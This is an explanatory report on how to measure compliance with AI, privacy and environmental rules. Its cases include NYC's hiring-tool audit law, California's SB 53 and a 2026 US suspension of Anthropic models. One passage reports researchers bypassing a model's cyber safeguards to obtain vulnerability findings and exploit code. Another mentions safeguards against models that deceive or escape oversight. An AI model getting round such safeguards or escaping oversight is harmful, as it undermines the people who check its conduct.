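The FTC has ordered companies in several cases to delete models as well as data, reasoning that a company that deletes only the data keeps what it learned from them. In 2021, for example, it ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photographs. By then the company had closed the app, renamed itself Paravision and released a newer model, which it said used none of those users' data. If so, it lost little by deleting the old models. Outsiders could not verify the claim from the new model's behaviour.

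The December 2023 order over Rite Aid's facial recognition system was broader. The FTC alleged that staff had followed wrongly flagged customers around shops, searched them or called the police. The order imposed no fine but banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to instruct third parties to do the same.

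Rite Aid said it had stopped using facial recognition in the shops concerned more than three years earlier, so the ban mainly prevented it from starting again. The company was already bankrupt when the FTC announced the order. After a second bankruptcy, it closed its last shops in October 2025, with about three years of the ban still to run. The absence of facial recognition from Rite Aid shops in 2028 will therefore not be evidence of how well the FTC enforced its order.

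It is harder to tell whether the deletion was carried out. FTC orders of this kind normally require sworn compliance reports. Because a company that lies in one risks further penalties, these reports are stronger evidence than a press release, but they are still the company's own account. There seems to be no public evidence that an outsider checked the deletion by Rite Aid or its suppliers. Convincing proof would include a list of every model and the data used to train it, deletion records and an inspection of the backups. This would be difficult to assemble now, since many of the people who ran those systems have presumably left. We can say only that the FTC ordered the deletion and that Rite Aid had a legal duty to carry it out.

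### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government forced a much faster change in June 2026. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

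CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the US directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic still disabled both models for everyone that day because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A researcher who read only the order would therefore have underestimated its effect.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The company said the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American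 organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a review. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

Millions of users could see that the model had been withdrawn, so no inspector was needed to confirm it. The evidence for the repair is weaker. The 99% figure comes from Anthropic, as does the report that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A government test is better evidence than a company's promise, but the public knows the result of this one only through the company. The result is also odd evidence of a repair, since the praise covered the old safeguards too. Either the original fault was minor, as Anthropic maintained, or the statement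 is too general to show what the new classifier achieved.

The repair also couldn't be permanent in any broad sense. Anthropic expected people to find other ways around the safeguards, and blocking one technique doesn't show that the next one will fail. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, which would allow testing before release. That promise may matter more than the classifier, but it is voluntary.

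It is debatable whether any of this was AI regulation. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, and they apply to many things besides AI. The Commerce Department did not announce that Anthropic had broken a rule for AI developers, and its letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts, and said the directive did not meet that standard.

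On the other hand, the government issued the directive for two particular models because of a weakness in a model's safeguards, and lifted it after Anthropic changed those safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the language of a licensing authority when he said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

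The directive seems best described as AI regulation but not as enforcement of an AI law, because it created a new restriction instead of responding to the breach of an existing one. A count of AI laws enforced should therefore leave it out, and it would not appear in a table of fines. It should be included in a list of the times a government compelled a change in an AI product, where few entries would have had such a large or immediate effect.

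### When the authority changes its mind

The Commerce Department lifted its restriction after Anthropic changed its safeguards. An authority can also cancel a remedy because it no longer thinks the company did anything wrong, as the FTC did with Rytr, the writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC's order, which became final in December 2024, barred the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials. A year later the FTC set the order aside, saying that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

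Control of the FTC had changed by the time it cancelled the Rytr order, although the facts about the product had not. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the commission when it cancelled the order, had voted against the case as a commissioner in 2024. The reversal therefore doesn't show that Rytr had complied or that the remedy had failed. Rytr was then free to bring the feature back but may have decided to leave it out. Finding out would require opening the product and trying to generate a review.

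## Measuring how many firms comply

Testing Rytr's product would show whether one company had gone back to an old practice. Most AI rules cover many companies, and for those we also need the compliance rate:

compliance rate = covered firms that obey the rule ÷ all covered firms

Calculating the compliance rate requires knowing which firms the rule covers and observing what those firms do. Both are much harder for AI rules than for a speed limit, where the rule applies to every car on the road and a camera can record each car's speed. Whether an AI rule covers a firm often depends on how its staff use a piece of software, and outsiders can't see the software or the staff.

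### New York City's hiring law

Employers use software to rank CVs, score applicants and decide whom to interview. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, regulates what it calls automated employment decision tools. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also make information about the audit public and notify candidates or employees.

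The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's selection rate is 0.8 times the men's. American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the result and notifies candidates, so even full compliance would not show that hiring was fair.

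Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched for the audits and notices in the autumn of 2023. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search as a determined job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed. Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had published an audit and 13 that had published a notice, including 11 that had published both.

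Wright and colleagues did not know how many of the 391 employers had to publish anything, so they refused to divide 18 by 391 and report a compliance rate of 5%. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could buy the same CV-scoring software, and the law would cover only the one that gave the score more weight than the interview. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, written by a partner in the study, points out that it is unclear how anyone would find out if a hiring manager in practice paid most attention to the software's score.

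An employer with no visible audit could therefore be in any of several situations:

| Why investigators found no audit | Did the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It uses a covered tool but has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It uses a covered tool and is still looking for an auditor | Yes |
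| It has an audit and has decided not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It published the audit in an obscure corner of its website | Arguably, since the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place |

Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, a state in which outsiders cannot tell a firm that breaks a rule from a firm the rule does not cover. The term describes only what the public knows, since each employer is still either obeying the law or breaking it. Notices are also harder to check because an employer may lawfully send them to applicants by email or post, and the students could not have seen those because they never submitted applications.

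### From no breaches to 95%

The search results still limit how many employers could have broken the rule on publishing audits. The share of the sample in breach ranges from zero, if none of the 373 employers without a visible audit used a covered tool, to 95%, if all of them did. The table shows some possibilities between these extremes, assuming the law covered all 18 employers that did publish.

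| Employers the law covers | Published an audit | In breach | Compliance rate | Breaches as a share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 39 | 18 | 21 | 46% | 5% |
| 98 | 18 | 80 | 18% | 20% |
| 196 | 18 | 178 | 9% | 46% |
| 391 | 18 | 373 | 5% | 95% |

A bigger sample would not narrow this range. If the students had searched 39,100 websites and found 1,800 audits, the breach rate could still be anything from zero to 95%. The uncertainty comes from not knowing which employers use covered tools, and only that information can reduce it.

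The emails to employers supplied a little of that information. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Accepting all 23 answers would lower the maximum only to about 90% of the sample. Another company said it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for jobs in New York. The law seems to have changed that company's conduct, but a search of its website would find nothing, just as it would for an employer breaking the law.

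There is also some evidence that breaches did occur in the city. Bias auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well advise this, because a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more than the maximum penalty for ignoring the law, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that level. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students began. This is what we would expect to see if employers hid bad results, but it does not prove that they did.

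Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over about 18 months. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including some from software vendors. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the United States by revenue), although more than 98% of these companies used software to track applications, according to an industry report. The 98% is the wrong denominator for a compliance rate because the law may not apply to all of these companies. Some tracking software does not score candidates, some companies may give the scores too little weight for the law to apply, and some may not hire in New York.

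The date of a search also matters because audits can disappear. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors posting each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier version. They dropped one audit from their data because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so anyone who wants to measure this year's compliance later needs to save the pages now.

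### Thirty-two companies, checked twice

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

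The department and the comptroller read the same documents under the same law and got very different results, so the department's figure is not reliable. The comptroller's review is fairly clearly the more trustworthy one. DLA Piper notes that the department had not used its own formal workbook for such cases or consulted the city's technology office. But the comptroller's 17 problems were only potential ones, and a single company could account for several of them, so they don't amount to a breach rate of 17 in 32.

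The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published audits, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review was therefore useful for judging the quality of published audits, but it could not show how many employers should have published one and hadn't.

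### Why nobody complained

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers and received only two about automated hiring tools, according to the comptroller's findings as reported by Hoodline (2026). In June 2025, its commissioner told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). After the comptroller's report, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

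That would be reassuring if job applicants could recognise a breach and report it. The number of complaints depends on several things:

complaints = people affected by a breach × share who notice × share of those who complain × share of complaints that arrive

The comptroller's staff tested the last of these by calling the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached the department. It told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

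Suppose employers that have published no audit use a covered tool on 4,000 applicants. If 2% of the applicants realise this, 10% of those complain and a quarter of the complaints reach the department, it receives two. The first two percentages are invented, and the last matches the test calls. The department could therefore receive two complaints whether thousands of people were affected or very few. Fixing the hotline would raise the total in this example only from two to eight. Most potential complaints are lost earlier, because an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that software made the decision, and even trained students struggled to find the documents.

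The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records and closer reviews of published audits. But Timko and Schmidt report that the department, citing limited resources, declined to create a process for finding breaches without complaints or to study why it received so few, even though it was relying on that low number. It also declined to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had found.

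Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no powers to investigate proactively, but the comptroller found that the law allowed proactive enforcement and the department rarely used it. If the comptroller is right, the department chose to rely on complaints.

The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner and more money. Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in early 2026. In May the department had 409 staff and was authorised to employ 561, the most in its history. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) listed recent actions against delivery apps, restaurant franchises, employment agencies and others, but described none of them as a case under Local Law 144. By autumn, AI had become more prominent in the department's plans. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation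 and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools.

New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. A bill introduced in the spring would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaint portal. Opening the portal would probably increase complaints even if employers behaved as before, and people may mistake the increase for a rise in violations.

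### Other ways to find out

New York's experience covers only some of the methods an authority can use to observe compliance. All of them have blind spots.

| Method | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Conduct that only the firm can see | Firms omit or improve awkward facts |
| Complaints | Breaches that people notice | Hidden breaches produce no complaints |
| Targeted inspections | Breaches at suspicious firms | The breach rate looks too high for firms in general |
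| Random audits | The rate among all firms | Auditors miss some breaches, and small samples are imprecise |
| Test purchases | How a firm treats an ordinary customer or applicant | The firm may recognise the tester |
| Automated scans | Whether a document is online | The scan cannot tell who had to publish |

Self-reports are easy to collect, but an authority has to know what is missing from them. American factories and sewage plants need permits to discharge wastewater, and they report their own discharges. The EPA wanted to halve the rate of serious breaches by the end of fiscal 2022. GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2021) found that only about 70% of facilities had complete enough data for the EPA to track their compliance. The EPA had also assessed records from 17 states, and only two states met its expectations for accuracy and completeness. GAO concluded that the EPA could not be certain whether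 it was making progress.

Suppose 20% of the facilities with good data are in serious breach at the start and 10% at the end, so that on paper the EPA has reached its target. If we know nothing about the 30% of facilities without good data, the true rate across all facilities could be anywhere from 14% to 44% at the start and from 7% to 37% at the end. These ranges overlap so much that the rate might have risen. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the facilities with poor data are unlikely to be all compliant or all in serious breach. But we can't assume that they breach at the same rate as the rest, since a plant with something to hide has a reason to keep poor records.

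Targeted inspections usually overstate how many firms break a rule. An authority with a hundred inspections to carry out should use most of them on firms it suspects, because that will stop more breaches. If 60 of those hundred firms are breaking the rule, the share among all firms is probably lower than 60%. A better method of choosing suspects could raise the number caught to 80 without any change in how firms behave.

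Random audits avoid this problem, and tax agencies have used them for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service closely examines a random sample of tax returns and combines the results with other data to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Its projections for 2022 suggest that Americans voluntarily paid about 85% of their taxes on time. Examiners don't find everything, so the agency uses a statistical model to adjust its estimates upwards for income they probably missed. It also needs a separate estimate for people who file no return. Even so, the 85% figure rests on much better evidence than any compliance estimate available for an AI law.

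The tax figures also show that self-reports are more accurate when someone else reports the same information. Americans misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers also report to the agency, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports. New York might get more honest answers from employers if software vendors had to name their customers. But a customer list would not show how much weight each employer gave to a score, and Wright and colleagues note that the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

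A random audit of the hiring law could solve both halves of the measurement problem. The department could pick 200 employers at random, require each to list its hiring software and explain how staff use the scores, and then check the answers through interviews and demonstrations. Suppose it found that the law covered 50 of them and that 20 of those complied. The estimated compliance rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is imprecise, but much better than a range from 5% to 100%. Employers would have to be legally required to answer, since those who reply voluntarily may differ from those who don't.

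Adding test applications would reveal the notices that employers send only to applicants. Automated scans are better suited to repeated checks, such as whether last year's audit is still on a website. They would work better if the city required a standard format and a central register, as Consumer Reports and Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Neither change would end null compliance, because an employer that decided the law did not cover it would be missing from the register too.

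### Firms that behave when watched

All these methods assume that what an inspector sees is typical. Two studies of pollution give reasons to doubt that.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's regulator and 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, it also paid auditors for accuracy.

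Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The reported compliance rate therefore fell even though plants were polluting less, so the auditors' reports alone would have made the reform look as if it had backfired.

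New York's employers also choose and pay the people who audit their hiring tools. The law requires these auditors to be independent, and some of the potential violations the comptroller identified concerned that requirement. We don't know whether bias auditors skew their results in their clients' favor, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. The department could find out by redoing a random sample of the audits with the original data.

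Accurate measurements can also mislead if firms know when they will happen. Many American air monitors take a reading only one day in six, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared this schedule with satellite measurements, which cover the other days too, and found that particle pollution was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap is small, but weather doesn't follow a six-day calendar, so someone was probably adjusting to the schedule. Local governments may have been partly responsible, since they issued more air quality warnings on monitored days. The monitors' readings were correct for the days they covered, but treating those days as typical understated pollution.

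An AI regulator could make the same mistake. If it told Tarn, the imaginary chatbot maker, that it would test for dangerous dosage advice on the first Monday of each month, Tarn could turn on a slow but careful filter on those days. The regulator would do better to test on random days, through ordinary customer accounts.

### Safety promises at the frontier

The makers of the most advanced AI models should be easier to study than New York's employers, because there are so few. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers don't always disclose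 how much computing they use, but outsiders can make a reasonable list of those covered and check whether each has published a framework.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the contents of twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores were low, ranging from 8% to 35%, but they measure quality rather than compliance. SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to a list of topics but doesn't set the standard the researchers used, so a weak framework may still be legal.

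SB 53 also requires developers to follow the framework they publish, so a detailed framework is riskier for a company because it contains more promises the company can break. A developer that promises to test each model for twelve named dangers before release breaks its promise if it skips any of them, whereas a promise to "assess relevant risks" would be hard to break. If regulators or journalists counted broken promises, the developer with the vaguest framework would look the most law-abiding. Developers may also revise their frameworks if they publish the change and their reasons, so a company can sometimes restore compliance by rewriting a promise.

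A dispute over OpenAI shows how hard it is to judge whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group said the company's framework required safeguards at that level against a model that might deceive or escape its overseers. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed this one could not. Fortune reported that California's attorney general, who alone can seek penalties under the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

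The Midas Project had a reasonable case if the framework's text is what counts, since OpenAI wrote it and the public had nothing else to rely on. OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, though, and a court might accept it. This is another form of null compliance, and it creates the same measurement problem. Everyone agrees that SB 53 covers OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell whether a company skipped a required safeguard or its framework didn't require that safeguard for that model. OpenAI made that judgment itself, as New York's employers did.

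The same method of setting limits works here. Suppose 25 of the promises in a developer's framework apply to a new model. Outsiders can confirm from published test results that the developer kept 10 of them, but they can't check the other 15, which concern internal matters such as who may copy the model or when staff must report a problem. The developer has therefore kept between 40% and 100% of its promises. To narrow that range, an inspector would need dated internal records, and would need to settle which promises applied before checking whether the developer kept them.

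The EU has a similar problem with its code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The number of signatories doesn't measure how many companies comply, because signing is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025 but has the same duties under the Act as companies that signed. Companies that accept the code's safety chapter send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. They need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office can compare promises with conduct much better than outsiders can.

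Incident reports are even harder to interpret. Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and outsiders cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. The office must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. Like a count of cases, the total in that summary will not show how many incidents developers failed to report.

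## Showing that enforcement caused the change

Suppose the regulator fines Tarn, the imaginary chatbot maker, for selling an untested version. Over the following year, the number of its forty rivals that test their products rises from 10 to 25. Some or all of those 15 companies might have started testing anyway. To measure the effect of the fine, we need to estimate what the rivals would have done without it, which researchers call the counterfactual. According to France's data protection authority, CNIL (2025), the conditions for a valid study of a regulation's effects include a counterfactual and a policy mature enough to have reached its full effect.

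Public claims about the effects of enforcement often don't address what would have happened without it. For example, MLex quoted a claim that fines from the CNIL and other European authorities had clearly changed how large platforms behave. That may well be true, but comparing the platforms before and after the fines can't show that the fines caused the change.

### Other reasons to comply

Tarn's rivals could have started testing for several reasons, and each would leave a somewhat different pattern.

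| Why the rivals started testing | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| They fear a fine like Tarn's | The change follows the fine and is largest where the regulator has power |
| Hospitals will buy only tested chatbots | Makers also test in countries without such a rule |
| A newspaper reported a poisoning | The change follows the article, even at firms the rule does not cover |
| They fear lawsuits from patients | The change is largest where patients can easily sue |
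| They were preparing for the rule's start date | The change begins before the regulator has acted against anyone |

These patterns overlap because a fine attracts publicity and gives patients' lawyers evidence, so some of the pressure from newspapers and lawsuits may itself result from enforcement.

Preparation is especially hard to classify, because a firm that complies early may fear a future penalty or may want to obey the law. *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) uses two GDPR requirements to learn something about the motive. Firms must tell people how they use personal data, and they must do so in plain language. An inspector can easily check whether a privacy policy contains the required information, but can't easily prove the text is too hard to read.

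The study used more than 585,000 privacy policies collected from about 75,000 German firms between 2014 and 2021. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, policies covered about 50% more topics and disclosed almost 80% more. They did not change this way when the EU adopted the law two years earlier. The number of topics jumped within weeks of the start date, too soon for fines under the new law to have caused the increase, and then levelled off. Readability hardly improved. One standard score worsened by 4% and another improved by 0.4%.

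Both duties came from the same law and began on the same day, so a general wish to obey the law doesn't explain why firms took one more seriously than the other. Ganglmair and colleagues argue that firms did what they expected regulators to check. It may also be that adding paragraphs takes less work than making legal text readable. To help separate these explanations, the study compared Germany's 16 state regulators, whose 2018 budgets ranged from roughly €5 to €44 per firm. If firms respond to expected enforcement, those with better-funded regulators should write more readable policies. They did on one of the two readability scores, but the result was only marginally significant. Moving from the poorest regulator to the richest would have offset about one percentage point of the 4% decline. The timing is good evidence that firms complied before anyone enforced the law, but there is weaker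 evidence that they complied because they feared enforcement.

### Why inspections and breaches rise together

Authorities usually inspect the firms they suspect most, so effective inspections can look useless. In the invented example below, each inspection halves a firm's chance of breaking the rule that year.

| Type of firm | Inspections a year | Breach rate without inspections | Breach rate with them |
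|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Average | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Careless | 2 | 60% | 15% |

Inspections cut the breach rate among careless firms by three-quarters. But a researcher who had only the number of inspections and the final breach rate would see breaches rise from 5% to 15% as inspections rose from none to two, so inspections would seem to have done nothing, or even to have made firms worse.

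Targeting can also make useless inspections look effective. Suppose a firm breaks a rule by accident about once every ten years, and the authority inspects it after each breach. The firm has about a 90% chance of complying the following year even if the inspection has no effect.

Random inspections would solve both problems, because inspected and uninspected firms would be alike on average. When authorities choose whom to inspect, researchers have to correct for that choice afterwards. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) did this for American paper mills. In a simple analysis, mills inspected more often in the past year were more likely to exceed their pollution limits. The estimated effect was 0.091 on the model's scale, where a positive number means more violations.

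The researchers then corrected for each mill's average inspection rate, so that a mill with a permanently bad record would not distort the result. They also estimated a mill's inspections from how often the authority inspected other mills in the same month, since a general increase in inspections is unlikely to be a response to one mill's conduct. With both corrections, the effect changed from 0.091 to −0.185, meaning that inspections reduced violations.

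### Twenty-four fines

The study was mainly about fines. It used records from 1988 to 1996 for 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in 23 jurisdictions, 15 run by state authorities and 8 by the EPA's regional offices. The mills had monthly limits on two pollutants, solid particles and organic waste that uses up oxygen in the water, and exceeded them 423 times. The authorities carried out 2,132 inspections but imposed only 24 fines for these breaches, averaging $48,000. Fifteen of the 23 authorities imposed none.

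Shimshack and Ward examined whether a mill was less likely to exceed its limits if the authority had fined any mill in the same jurisdiction during the previous year. They controlled for season, paper prices, mill size, and lasting differences between states, among other things. On average, a fine reduced the probability of a violation across the state by about two-thirds in the following year.

Most of the reduction came from general deterrence, the effect of punishing one party on the conduct of others. The effect common to every mill in the state was a 64% reduction, which shrank to about 27% in the second year. Including the extra effect on the fined mill raised the initial reduction to 67%, but that extra effect was too small to distinguish from chance. A study that followed only the fined mills would have missed nearly all the benefit.

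According to the study, fines averaging $48,000 had a large effect because mills didn't know how willing their authority was to punish anyone until they saw a neighbour fined. This raised their estimate of the chance that a breach would lead to a penalty, which increased the expected fine even if the penalty itself remained small.

The researchers also examined 44 formal actions without a fine, such as administrative orders and notices of non-compliance, and detected no effect on violations. The estimate was fairly precise, so chance alone probably didn't hide a large effect on other mills. But authorities may take these actions when they expect violations, and the study corrected for this less thoroughly than for inspections. These actions may also matter as a step towards a fine.

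These results are based on very few fines. If 2% of mills exceed a limit in an average month, a state with ten mills can expect 2.4 violations a year. Cutting that by two-thirds leaves 0.8, so one leaking pipe could noticeably change a state's result. The main analysis also treats mills as independent of each other, although a new governor could affect every mill in a state by tightening several environmental policies at once. A rougher analysis used state totals instead of counting each mill as separate evidence. It still found a significant fall in violations after fines, but it can't rule out that a new governor's policies caused the fall.

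The other weakness is that the mills measured and reported their own pollution. If a fine on a neighbouring mill made managers more likely to falsify their reports, reported violations would fall even if pollution did not. Shimshack and Ward point out that employees could go to prison for false reporting, a harsher penalty than a pollution fine. They also found that mills did not report significantly more violations when an inspector was present, including in the year after a fine.

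That check is reassuring but limited, because inspectors had to discuss their plans with the mill's managers first and the law prohibited purely random inspections. A mill could therefore cut its pollution for the visit and report the lower figure truthfully, and the researchers acknowledge that their test would miss this. The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat gives some reason to worry about reports when nobody independently repeats the measurements.

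Other research supports the direction of the result. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviews evidence, mostly from the United States, that consistently shows inspections and sanctions reduce later violations both at the targeted firm and elsewhere. They also reduce emissions, so the improvement isn't limited to fewer recorded breaches. The wider survey by Alm and Shimshack agrees but adds that authorities need other tools besides deterrence. Both reviews share an author with the study of paper mills, so they aren't fully independent of it, but they cover work by many other researchers.

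### From paper mills to AI developers

The makers of the most advanced AI models would certainly hear about a fine on one of their rivals. They would learn something new about the AI Office's willingness to punish from its first fine, as the mills did from a fine, so it is reasonable to expect some general deterrence.

There is much less reason to expect a two-thirds fall among model makers. The mills had numerical limits and could often comply by maintaining their equipment better. A model maker might have to delay a product worth billions, and because its duties are vaguer, it could argue that its case differs from that of a rival that was fined. If the rival appealed, the others would also not know for years whether the fine was lawful.

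Like the mills, employers that use hiring software in New York City are numerous and fall under a single authority. But most are not large industrial sites that must report their conduct every month. Shimshack (2019), in *Written Testimony prepared for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, cautioned that the environmental research disproportionately covers larger polluters.

The AI Office's dialogues with companies may still be useful despite the finding about formal notices. The study of paper mills did not examine meetings or advice, and a company with a new and unclear duty may need more guidance than a mill with a fixed limit. Shimshack told Congress that evidence on cooperative methods was thinner and more mixed than evidence on inspections and fines. He judged that cooperative methods can supplement traditional enforcement but not replace it.

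The testimony also described research on "enforcement leakage". When one American state enforced water pollution rules more strictly, competitors in other states had a reason to produce more, and their pollution rose. Leakage reduces the real benefit of enforcement and can make that benefit look larger than it is. If strict enforcement cuts breaches by ten in one state and adds four in another, comparing the two states suggests that enforcement prevented 14 breaches, but the national total has fallen by only six. Something similar could happen if strict supervision in the EU led customers to switch to developers elsewhere.

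### The same rules in different countries

A law that starts on different dates in different places provides a better counterfactual than a simple before-and-after comparison. *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2016) studied two sets of EU rules meant to reduce market abuse and make companies more open with investors. Member states adopted the rules at different times, partly because their legislative procedures differed, so in any given month the researchers could compare countries that had adopted a rule with countries that had not yet. A worldwide financial shock would be less likely to distort this comparison because it would affect both groups.

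The rules increased liquidity, which is how easily investors can trade shares without moving the price. The increase was larger in countries that implemented the rules more strictly and had a history of stringent securities regulation. Christensen and colleagues found that adopting common rules widened the gap between these countries and those with weaker regulation.

This fits Bhattacharya and Daouk's finding that insider trading laws had no effect on the cost of equity until somebody enforced them. The staggered dates are good evidence that the EU rules caused some of the change, but weaker evidence that strict enforcement caused the difference between countries, because a country with a strict regulator may also have better courts or more demanding investors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) goes further, saying that newer research has established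 that enforcement changes markets, and not the reverse. That may be right for the SEC, whose actions much of this research examines, but new regulators have not yet produced such evidence.

These results suggest that the parts of the AI Act that depend on national authorities may not lead to the same conduct in every country, even though the text is the same. The gap between strict and lax countries could grow after the rules take effect.

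### Fines on other people's cookies

Websites in Europe need visitors' consent before they place tracking cookies, and refusing should be as easy as accepting. At the end of 2021, the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making refusal harder. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) examined whether other websites then changed, using archived copies of 11,364 sites in 30 countries from September 2018 to September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a cookie banner throughout, the share with both an accept and a reject button rose from 3% to 31%.

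The study reports that in France, 16% more sites had a reject button by March 2022, and a further 22% by September. It found no similar rise after the CNIL published recommendations in January 2020, or after the grace period for following them ended in March 2021. Because the CNIL had not fined most of the sites in the sample, the increase looks like general deterrence.

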